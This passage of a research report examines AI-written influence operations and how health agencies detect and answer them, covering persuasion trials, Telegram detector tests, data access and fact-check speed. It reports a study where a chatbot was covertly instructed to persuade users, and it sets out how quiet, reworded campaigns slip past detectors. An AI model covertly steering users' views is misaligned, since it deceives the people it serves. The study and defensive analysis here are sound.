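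Other operations used AI mostly to do routine work faster. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that the Russian operation used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank, which hired unwitting staff and aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles that a dozen online news outlets published.

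Drozdiak adds that the effect on the midterms is hard to determine, partly because some campaigns target a broad subject, such as support for Ukraine, rather than a single race. AI companies also see only the operations that use their products and that their investigators catch, so these cases are weak evidence of how common such operations are.

People planned these operations and used AI to write or illustrate messages for a public audience. None of the accounts describes a chatbot arguing with voters one at a time. The closest trial result is therefore the 6-point shift among people paid to read a written message, but most people who come across such a message online don't read it to the end.

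### People who must first be reached

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Trials with recruited participants measure acceptance among people who are paid to give the message their attention. These participants hear no opposing arguments at the same time and can't turn to something else.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in the same group of people. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and paid 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive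 conversation on the same subject. The rest used the ordinary chatbot with no persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21.

Many people in the stealth group never received the message. After five weeks, only a third had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40 percent never saw one, and the subject came up in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Those who did receive the message shifted by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The stealth chatbot usually wrote about 54 words on basic income, in passing, while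 the open one wrote 212. Users also rated the stealth chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The experiment tests what happens when a company secretly changes its own chatbot, so the result may not apply to an outsider who runs fake accounts. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than ordinary use would. But Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might have a larger effect. Even an effect of 0.034 standard deviations could matter in a close election. Still, few people talk to chatbots about politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

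Opponents can also weaken the second step. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those who first read that the chatbot was biased against their party were persuaded less. In an election, someone would accuse any chatbot that took sides of bias. The same accusation would also weaken a health ministry's honest chatbot.

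### What it costs to persuade one person

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot and of persuading them. They bought advertisements from Meta that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and counted how many did. They assumed that each conversation would raise support for a policy by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after a month in their own survey experiment. Dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05 gives the cost per persuaded voter.

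| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes gained at the largest scale considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting a chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 | Not estimated |
| Meta advertisement that also pays $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 | 57,000, if 130 million adults saw it |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 | 5,500 |
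| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

The chatbot looks cheaper than video in the table because Chen and colleagues assumed that conversations would work as well in the real world as in their experiment, but that the video would not. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, instead of the median, 14 percent. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 percent of its original size, it would cost about $340 to $530. The chatbot's effect should probably be reduced by less than the video's, because someone who chooses to click on a chat invitation may well pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But it should be reduced somewhat, because the Meta users engaged less with the chatbot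 than the survey participants had.

Recruitment was also slow. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the remaining cost was for recruitment. Better models would make each conversation more persuasive, but would not by themselves bring in more people.

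The figures apply only to campaigns in which the organiser pays for each listener. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media with AI-written posts might be more cost-effective, but they did not test this.

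## Can social listening detect an AI-written campaign?

Social listening can show a health agency what people are talking about, but usually not whether someone has organised the discussion. Its purpose, according to WHO's *Social Listening* (2021), is to understand people's concerns and respond to them, so it often matters little who started a rumour. A parent frightened of a vaccine by a neighbour's post needs much the same answer as one frightened by a post that a foreign army wrote under a local name.

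Who organised a campaign matters when an agency wants to know how many people really hold a view, whether one good answer will settle the matter, or whom to hold responsible. Comments rarely identify the organiser, so investigators look at when the accounts were created, where they log in from, which ones act together and who pays for them.

DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, describes a domestic and a foreign operation that targeted the same pages. Both commented on posts by Kilusang Mayo Uno, a labour federation, and in one thread a profile from an influence operation replied to another. A team doing ordinary social listening would probably have missed the organisers and seen only Filipinos arguing about a union.

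Reuters traced a different campaign through its paperwork, including a contract that nobody could have found by reading comments. According to Interaksyon's *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines*, the company InfinitUs had an August 2023 contract for "guiding public opinion" on Facebook and X, and it wrote progress reports for the Chinese embassy. Reuters identified at least ten Facebook accounts that belonged to what InfinitUs called an "army" in its reports. Meta removed them after Reuters alerted it.

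### The campaign against Sinovac

In spring 2020, the US military began a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese medical aid. From an air force base in Tampa, Florida, soldiers and contractors ran social media accounts that posed as local people. The posts attacked Chinese masks and test kits, and later the Chinese vaccine Sinovac, which in March 2021 became the first Covid vaccine available in the country. Other accounts told Muslims in Central Asia that Chinese vaccines contained pork. The campaign ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

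Reuters revealed the anti-vaccine campaign on 14 June 2024, in an investigation that TimesLIVE also published as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). People inside the technology companies and the government had already known about it for years.

| When | Who knew | How they knew | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | Facebook staff | They identified the fake accounts easily | Nothing |
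| Early 2021 | The White House's National Security Council | Facebook told it | Nothing |
| Late 2021 | The Pentagon | An internal review after complaints | Nothing at the time |
| 2022 | Researchers at Stanford University | They studied some of the same accounts | That fake accounts were spreading pro-Western messages |
| June 2024 | Reuters | Interviews with more than two dozen people, documents and technical data | The campaign against Chinese vaccines |

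X also investigated at some point, and used internet addresses and browser data to link more than 150 accounts to the military's operation in the Middle East and Central Asia. The campaign was not hard to detect for a company with such data. A person with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's audit told Reuters that the main contractor had done too little to hide where the accounts came from. The public did not learn about the campaign for four years, mostly because the people who knew about it did not disclose it.

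The Philippine health department was already listening to the public in those years. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, reported in August 2021 that the department's system combined online and manual sources. UNDP listed uses for such a system, including tracking trending topics, measuring sentiment and finding "super-spreaders" of misinformation. Searching for super-spreaders comes closest to searching for an organiser, but it finds accounts with a wide reach, genuine or fake, and the military's accounts had only tens of thousands of followers between them. The Philippine Senate's briefing note on the affair, *Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2024), cites Reuters, not the health department, for the disclosure.

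Social listening could record the public mood. For *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* (2022), Amit, Pepito and colleagues interviewed 35 people in July and August 2021 and found that many wanted to avoid Sinovac. One woman in the Manila region twice registered for vaccination and stayed away, then went the third time because she knew the vaccine would not be Sinovac. A health worker objected that Sinovac had not published its results at first, and that the health department had once said the vaccine was not for health workers.

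Others distrusted vaccines in general because of Dengvaxia, a dengue vaccine. The government had given it to more than 800,000 schoolchildren before reports emerged that it could make a later dengue infection more severe in children who had not had the disease before vaccination.

These people had reasons of their own, and a health agency would have been right to answer them. But the same reasons would have made the military's posts sound like ordinary Filipino opinion. Polls gave no warning of the campaign either. In polls that UNDP cites, vaccine hesitancy fell from 84 percent in February 2021 to 52 percent in June, as more people got vaccinated. Hesitancy might have fallen faster without the campaign, but the polls cannot show that. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them.

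Responsibility for individual posts was still disputed after the disclosure. The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document dated 25 June 2024 in which the Pentagon admitted to questioning Sinovac's safety and efficacy in messages to Philippine audiences. But a Pentagon spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the Philippine posts Reuters had cited. He declined to say whether contractors had run the accounts. X had concluded from its own data that the accounts were part of a coordinated campaign, but coordination alone does not show who directed it.

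### Invented campaigns among real channels

Many coordination detectors rely on repeated text, and an AI-written campaign removes that clue. Testing whether detectors still work without it is hard because outsiders seldom know which accounts on a real platform belong to a campaign. A study from October 2026 avoided this problem by adding invented campaigns to real data.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages, posted in English and Russian between March and August 2025, from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. They chose the channels for their coverage of the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts. They added the campaigns to their own copy of the data and posted nothing on Telegram.

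Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. As cover, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, imitating the style of a real channel and reacting to that day's headlines. Each channel also published one or four posts a day about an invented story. Some stories named a fictitious organisation, such as a relief group that diverted aid convoys. Others were vague, such as a rumour that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The channels in a campaign copied the story word for word, reworded it, translated it or retold it in their own voices. The researchers also varied the timing and the use of links, and set each campaign in either a calm fortnight or the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. They built 20 kinds of campaign and generated each one three times.

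Five detectors then ranked all the channels by how suspicious they looked. Each detector's score in the table is the chance that it ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1.00, and guessing scores 0.50.

| What the detector compares | Score when campaigns gave that signal | Score when the signal was weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
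| The same link within an hour | 1.00 (shared link) | About 0.50 (no link) |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 (posts close together) | 0.42–0.54 (posts hours apart) |
| Similar wording within six hours | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.63–0.95 (reworded posts, no link) |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague campaign post a day) |

The detector that compares meaning converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. It found every campaign that published four posts a day per channel, including the ones in two languages and the ones that ran during the war. Rewording a claim doesn't hide a campaign that repeats it often, which is a better result for defenders than the first three rows of the table suggest.

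The detector did much worse on quiet campaigns, in which each of ten channels published one vague campaign post a day. An analyst has time to read only the channels at the top of the list. Despite the detector's seemingly high scores of 0.87 and 0.94, its ten highest-ranked channels included on average one campaign channel when the posts were reworded, and fewer than one when each channel used its own voice.

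The quiet campaign's channels were hard to tell apart from the most repetitive genuine channels, which also resemble each other closely. The detector measures how much of a channel's output matches the output of its five closest neighbours. In a loud campaign, 4 of every 14 posts pushed the story, and in a quiet one, 1 of every 11 did. If each of those quiet posts matched one post from each of five partners, the channel would score about 0.45. In a week with no campaign, the median genuine channel scored 0.14, but one in ten scored 0.44 or more. This calculation is rough, since some campaign posts would not match and some ordinary posts would.

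The detector's mistakes fell unevenly on political communities. For each campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80 percent of the campaign channels and counted the genuine channels that it flagged. For campaigns with four posts a day, it flagged at most 0.3 percent. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, it flagged 16.6 percent:

- 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels
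- 29 percent of channels that collect open-source intelligence
- 27 percent of channels aligned with Iran
- 16 percent of pro-Russian channels
- 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels
- no Israeli channels

The detector that compares wording made a different pattern of mistakes. During the war it flagged five of the corpus's eight Israeli channels (62.5 percent) and 8 percent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but the cause probably does. Channels were at risk if they relayed the same news agencies or echoed the same government, and how many such channels a political community has depends on how it gets its news.

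In some ways, the test was easier than detecting a real campaign. The stories were fictional, so no genuine channel was repeating them. A real campaign might push the "Ebola business" rumour, which many Congolese already repeat, and its posts would be mixed in with theirs. Real organisers can also adapt, use human writers or build up accounts over months. The test was harder in another way, because the detectors did not look at the age of accounts. The fake channels had little history, which a platform could use as a further clue.

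Quiet campaigns may also be less persuasive. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot bring up basic income discreetly over eight weeks, many users never saw the message and opinions hardly moved. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated discussion, where the effect of 80 coordinated accounts nearly disappeared when they posted an eighth as often. The simulated participants were language models, so this is weaker evidence than Velez and colleagues' experiment with voters. Neither study tested ten channels that each repeat a rumour daily for a year.

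### How many genuine channels would a detector flag?

An error rate of 16.6 percent is too high for screening a whole platform. Among 195 genuine channels, the detector would wrongly flag about 32. It would also catch 8 of the 10 campaign channels, leaving 40 channels to check, one in five of them part of the campaign. A small team could check those in a few days.

Now suppose the same ten campaign channels are hidden among 100,000 genuine ones. The detector still catches eight, but it also flags about 16,600 genuine channels. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 350 eight-hour days. The table repeats the calculation for a platform where campaigns are much more common, and for loud campaigns, using the 0.3 percent error rate.

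| Type of campaign | Genuine channels | Campaign channels | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 195 | 10 | 8 | 32 | 1 in 5 |
| Quiet | 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 16,600 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Quiet | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 16,600 | 1 in 22 |
| Loud | 195 | 10 | 8 | Fewer than 1 | More than 9 in 10 |
| Loud | 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 300 | 1 in 39 |
| Loud | 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 300 | Nearly 3 in 4 |

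The detector is equally accurate in all three quiet rows, but campaigns are rarer in some than in others. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for an uncommon disease, because most positive results come from people who don't have it.

The true error rate on a large platform could be higher or lower than 16.6 percent. Among 100,000 channels, each genuine channel is more likely to have close neighbours, which would raise its score. But the 195 channels followed the same wars, and posts on a platform where most people write about football, cooking and their families would be more varied, which would lower the scores. A defender would also have to choose the detector's threshold without knowing which channels were fake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could set theirs to catch 80 percent because they had created the campaigns themselves.

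If a second check using independent evidence kept all eight campaign channels and wrongly kept only 1 percent of the genuine ones, the list would shrink from about 16,600 channels to 174. The check would have to use something other than the content of posts, because channels whose posts are similar in meaning tend to be similar in wording too. Login addresses or account histories could work, but outsiders can rarely see them.

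False positives are a particular concern for health agencies because infodemic teams ask clinics, pastors and radio stations to give the same advice at about the same time, each in their own words. A detector that compares meaning could easily mistake their messages for an AI-written campaign. An agency that didn't check the detector's flags might report its own trusted messengers.

The Telegram results also suggest a limit to Insecurity Insight's finding that nobody was organising the harmful talk about Ebola in May 2026. The group's analysts read public posts and comments, where they might well have spotted a loud campaign but might have missed a quiet one. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against a quiet campaign.

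Listening teams can still notice things that a detector would not, such as a claim that surges online but that hotline staff and door-to-door volunteers never hear. This mismatch doesn't prove there is a campaign, because the two sources may reach different people, but it would be reasonable to ask specialists to look at the accounts posting the claim. Nobody appears to have tested how often such a mismatch points to a real campaign, and a campaign too small to cause a surge would not produce one.

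### Telling whether AI wrote a message

Looking for machine-written text would be simpler, but people can hardly recognise it. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which people identified AI text with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. They add that detection software is also unreliable, especially on texts written to escape detection and on short texts, which include most social media posts.

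The Telegram study seems to contradict this. A simple program that looked at patterns of letters scored 0.96 at telling AI-written posts from real posts by the same channels, in both English and Russian. Part of that score came from differences in subject and date, since the program still scored 0.66 when the researchers replaced the AI posts with genuine posts from a few months earlier. But the language model clearly had a recognisable style.

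Test conditions explain most of the difference. The program learned from labelled examples of the same model imitating the same channels, while people in such tests usually see a text without any examples. A defender facing an unknown model, with no labelled examples, would be somewhere in between. Even a detector that scored 0.96 would wrongly flag many posts on a platform where few posts belong to campaigns.

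Knowing that AI wrote a post would not show that the post belongs to a campaign. A nurse in Bunia can legitimately use a chatbot to translate advice into Swahili, and an organiser can give AI-written lines to real people to post from their own accounts. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, call the second practice "cyborg propaganda" and argue that nobody can identify such campaigns from isolated messages. An investigator has to follow many accounts over time to see what role each one takes and how they adapt to feedback. WHO's listening platform EARS sorted posts by topic, so it would have recorded what those accounts talked about but not how they worked together.

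Detection may get harder as ordinary people write more with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis explored this, partly by accident, in a simulation of the Telegram channels they studied. A language model played 100 of the channels, imitating each one's real description and sample posts, and read a feed that included real posts from 20 official bodies and state media. They then added campaign channels and reran the detectors, which all failed. The detector that compares meaning had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in the real data, but it scored about 0.6 in the simulation. When set to catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 genuine ones.

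The main reason was that the simulated channels were far too alike. Their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels, so the ordinary background already looked like a coordinated campaign. The simulated campaign channels also published more ordinary posts, about 45 a day instead of 10, which diluted the signal further.

Real platforms are unlikely to become as uniform as the simulation, in which one model wrote everything in response to the same headlines. People use different models and ask them to express their own opinions, so the fortyfold gap is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. Some shift towards uniformity is plausible, though, and it would matter most for the one detector in the study that still worked on reworded posts. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how much more alike genuine posts have become. The gap is also a reason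 for caution about the simulation by He and colleagues, since language models that all write alike may also shift their stated opinions together more than people do.

In the simulation, the detector also wrongly flagged ordinary channels that had picked up the campaign's claims. In some runs, ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts in their feeds. They rarely forwarded the posts but began to repeat the claims in their own words. In two runs, 15 ordinary channels did this, writing 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. In each run, the detector wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels, 11 of which had repeated the claims. If people behave similarly, a platform that removed every flagged account would silence some of those the campaign had persuaded, and infodemic teams would want to hear from them.

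### Who can see the data

Olejnik and colleagues note that researchers, journalists and civil society groups often cannot see a campaign's structure, because platforms restrict access, the data is scattered across services, and the signals may become clear only afterwards. Platforms have withdrawn some of the access that outsiders once had. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and most academics could not afford the paid versions. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepted applications from academic and non-profit researchers but not from commercial newsrooms, such as the news agency that had exposed the campaign against Sinovac.

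Telegram still offers an official interface for collecting public posts, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis used. But it moderates little and does not publish data on the campaigns it removes. The researchers could download a million messages but had no confirmed campaign on which to test their detectors.

The European Union has gone furthest in forcing platforms to share data. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU for data that is already public, in real time where technically possible. Since 29 October 2025, researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show they can protect the data. Their research must concern what the law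 calls systemic risks in the EU, and the law lists harm to public health and the manipulation of a platform through fake accounts among the things to consider.

Access to non-public data could greatly help detection, because it might include the kind of account data that X used to trace posts to Tampa. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, so researchers may not get everything they ask for. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

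The law is more useful for studying past campaigns than for responding to emergencies. A regulator must approve each request for non-public data before the platform shares it, and an infodemic team in an emergency needs data from the past two weeks. Public data can come faster, but the detectors missed quiet campaigns in that kind of data. These duties don't apply to platforms below the user threshold, which included Telegram in early 2024, when it reported about 41 million users in the EU.

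The law also offers limited help outside the EU, where infodemic teams do much of their work. A researcher who wants data about fake accounts in Manila or Bunia has to connect the request to a risk in the EU, and a health ministry doesn't qualify for access because it is not a research organisation. A ministry outside Europe therefore depends largely on what a platform chooses to tell it. In 2020 and 2021, Facebook told the Pentagon and then the White House what it knew about the military's accounts. Reuters does not report that anyone warned the Philippine health department.

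## Can corrections keep pace when messages multiply?

A health agency can answer a rumour without knowing who started it. Infodemic teams answer narratives, so one answer can serve everyone who asks the same question in different words, whereas replying to an AI-scale campaign message by message would be hopeless.

### A model of a team's capacity

Suppose a team hears 40 narratives in a week, each expressed in 100 messages, and has time to answer 20 of the narratives. If an organiser uses AI to turn every message into 100 versions, the number of messages rises from 4,000 to 400,000, but the 20 answers still cover half the narratives. If the organiser instead invents new narratives until there are 400, the 20 answers cover 5 percent of them.

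The drop is smaller if people pay more attention to some of the 400 than to others. Suppose the second most popular narrative gets half as much attention as the most popular one, the third gets a third as much, and so on. A team that always answers the 20 most popular would then cover 84 percent of the attention in an ordinary week and 55 percent in the worst one.

| Week | Messages | Narratives | Share of narratives answered | Share of attention covered |
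|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4,000 | 40 | 50% | 84% |
| A hundred times as many rewordings | 400,000 | 40 | 50% | 84% |
| Ten times as many narratives | 40,000 | 400 | 5% | 55% |

These numbers are invented, but attention can be very concentrated. In one week of June 2026, five posts drew more than half of the comments about Ebola that Insecurity Insight collected.

Choosing the popular narratives is harder than the model implies. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) studied 135 false, misleading or unsupported narratives that spread on Twitter around the 2022 American midterm elections. About 1.8 million posts expressed them, some 13,000 per narrative, which is too many to answer one by one. Fact-checkers answered 63 narratives, or 47 percent, and those accounted for 52 percent of the posts,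 little better than if they had chosen at random. Whether they answered a narrative depended more on the type of claim than on how fast it spread. They answered all nine narratives about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. These fact-checkers worked for separate organisations, though, and a health team with a shared listening report might choose better.

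Real campaigns seem to have multiplied messages far more than narratives. DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how on 20 September 2023 the site stopped copying other outlets' articles word for word and began rewriting them with an OpenAI model. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times the earlier level, it covered a wider range of topics, and a survey experiment found the articles as persuasive as before. But the site helped spread only a dozen or so wholly invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Most of the other articles probably served to make it look like a real newspaper.

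A larger operation shows a similar imbalance. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted at least 207 provably false claims from the network over a different period. That count leaves out misleading stories that nobody can prove false, so the number of narratives was probably higher, though still tiny compared with the number of articles.

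AI could change this, because an organiser can cheaply try out hundreds of storylines and drop the ones that fail. Responders would not know in advance which storylines would fail and could be ignored.

### What rewording still does

Rewording messages does not add to the workload in the model, but it may change what readers think other people believe. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, took posts from two real disinformation campaigns, about the 2020 American election and the origins of COVID-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. They randomly assigned 1,200 people to see the reworded posts, identical copies or unrelated posts. Those who saw the reworded posts thought more people agreed with the campaign's broad story than did those who saw unrelated posts. Identical copies did not significantly change this perception, but their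 effect was not significantly different from that of the rewordings. Neither version significantly increased belief across the whole sample.

A correction that only refutes the claim does nothing about this false impression of agreement. If a health agency has a favourable survey result, for example that most parents in the district plan to vaccinate, it could add that to the correction.

The model also depends on a team recognising a reworded message as part of a narrative it has already answered. Software can do some of this work. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested it on Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write short corrections and rate each other's. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The researchers searched two weeks of posts on Bluesky, a rival platform, for 340 written claims from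 X posts that had received a note shown to everyone. The X posts dated from the last week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims on Bluesky, in 916 matches between a claim and a post.

This makes it possible to reuse one answer many times. However, when the researchers automated the matching, about 73 percent of the notes their software attached belonged on the post, and the software found 70 percent of the known matches. More than one note in four would be on the wrong post, which a health ministry could hardly accept without a person checking each match. The test left out claims that depended on an image or video.

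### How quickly answers arrive

False claims about Ebola were circulating within 12 hours of WHO's emergency declaration in May 2026. In the 48 hours after the first confirmed reports, Gounder's monitoring account found 640 videos about Ebola, with more than 68 million views. Most may not have been false, since a narrower search for words such as "bioweapon" and "cover up" found 50 videos with 2.6 million views. Listening reports take much longer to produce. Insecurity Insight published its June briefing a week after monitoring ended, and the Red Cross in Congo received each analysis of its volunteers' notes within about two weeks.

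Researchers have timed Community Notes more precisely than any health agency's answers. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) covers 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives separate estimates for the same system, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) looks only at health posts. *The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examines popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024.

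| What researchers timed | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A post on X gets half of its first 36 hours' reposts | 6.25 hours on average | Chuai and colleagues |
| Post to visible note | Median 18.1 hours, mean 61.4 | Chuai and colleagues |
| Post to first helpful note | Median 15.3 hours, mean 65.7 | *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* |
| Health post to first note, then from note to verdict | Median 10.4 hours, then 7.2 | *Beyond the Crowd* |
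| False hurricane claim to visible note | Mean 46 hours, for the 10 percent that got one | ISD |
| Election narrative to first professional fact-check | Median 4 days | Wack and colleagues |

Most Community Notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X published 91,670, or about 11 percent, of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta, which runs a similar system, publishes about 6 percent. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* reports that false claims about children's vaccines on Instagram went without a note even after the news agency AFP had refuted them. Meta told Indicator that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its former American fact-checking programme.

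Chuai and colleagues compared posts that got a visible note with similar posts that did not, and estimated that a note cut later reposts by 62 percent. The reduction was 68 percent when the note appeared four to eight hours after the post, and 46 percent when it took 20 to 24 hours. But Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have usually appeared after a post has already received about 80 percent of its engagement. A 62 percent cut in the remaining 20 percent would prevent only about 12 percent of total engagement.

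Slow answers are more useful than these figures suggest because a narrative can last much longer than a post, as the "Ebola business" rumour did. In Arora and colleagues' data, 48 percent of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after X had approved a note on the claim, so they could have carried a correction from the moment they went up. This works less well for short-lived narratives. In the 2022 election, an average of 79 percent of a narrative's posts went out before the fact-check did.

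Faster publication can also make manipulation easier. Laprevotte replayed X's records under a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes X has already published. Adding this rule to X's own would have published 35,945 more notes, and notes approved under both would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. It would also have made it harder for a single hostile account to block a note. But five established accounts working together could have got 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0 percent under X's rules alone. The organiser of an AI-scale campaign could build up five such accounts.

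### Prebunking before the 2024 election

Responders can avoid some of the delay by answering a rumour before it spreads. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tested AI-written answers of this kind in a trial shortly before the 2024 American presidential election (*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, July 2026). They surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November, and 4,385 of them again a week after the vote.

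The researchers assigned each voter to one of two subjects: claims that non-citizens were voting in large numbers, or claims that voter rolls were full of dead and impossibly old people. Some voters received a refutation of two rumours on their subject. The rest received neutral material on making a plan to vote or on the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated all the material, which voters received either as an article or through a chatbot. The researchers had refined the model's instructions after experts reviewed earlier drafts. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours and rated their agreement with each rumour from 0 to 10.

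Before the experiment, the average rating was about 4.7. After reading the rumours, people who had received neutral material agreed with them 0.19 points more than before, and those who had received the refutation agreed 0.13 points less. The gap between the groups was 0.32 points, and it had narrowed to 0.20 by the second survey. Prebunking also reduced belief in rumours on the subject a person had not been assigned, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. That effect may have been larger because participants never read an article promoting those rumours.

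The effect is small compared with the gap between the parties. Before the trial, Republicans rated the rumours at about 7 and Democrats at about 2.5. The trial covered only false rumours, so it does not show whether prebunking made people more doubtful of true reports of election problems.

Articles did about as well as chatbots at reducing belief in rumours, although only 624 people were assigned to the article format, so the trial could have missed a small difference. The result is still encouraging for health teams with little money, because they can print an article, translate it or read it on the radio.

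Prebunking immediately raised trust in the national election by 0.16 points, but by the second survey the gain was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Republican candidate had won by then, which shifted Republicans' confidence in the election by about one point, several times the effect of the prebunking. Events during an outbreak can overwhelm a health campaign in the same way, for example if a clinic runs out of supplies the week after a ministry's broadcast.

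The researchers randomly assigned 8,093 people, but about a third either did not complete the first survey or were removed by the survey company for hasty or careless answers. This could bias the comparison if the refutations drove away the firmest believers. As in the chatbot trials, the researchers also showed participants the material, so they did not have to find it themselves.

Prebunking only helps against a rumour that responders expect. Outbreak rumours are fairly predictable. Gounder listed seven storylines that return with each new virus, such as the claim that a simple cure is being hidden. In the model, suppose 10 of the 20 answers a team writes each week address storylines like these. If the team prepared those 10 before the outbreak, it could write its 20 weekly answers about other narratives and cover 30 of the 40 narratives instead of 20.

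### AI tools for responders

AI can also help responders monitor public discussion and write messages. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies Against Health Misinformation* (Cianciulli, Santoro and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 studies of such tools, more than half of them about monitoring. Some programs did very well in tests, and one recognised anti-vaccine posts on Instagram with over 97 percent accuracy. But many studies measured indirect indicators of the results health agencies want, and the reviewers say it remains hard to turn accurate models into tools that agencies can use. Only one of the 63 studies came from WHO's African region, so there is little evidence on how the tools would handle discussion of Ebola in Swahili or Lingala.

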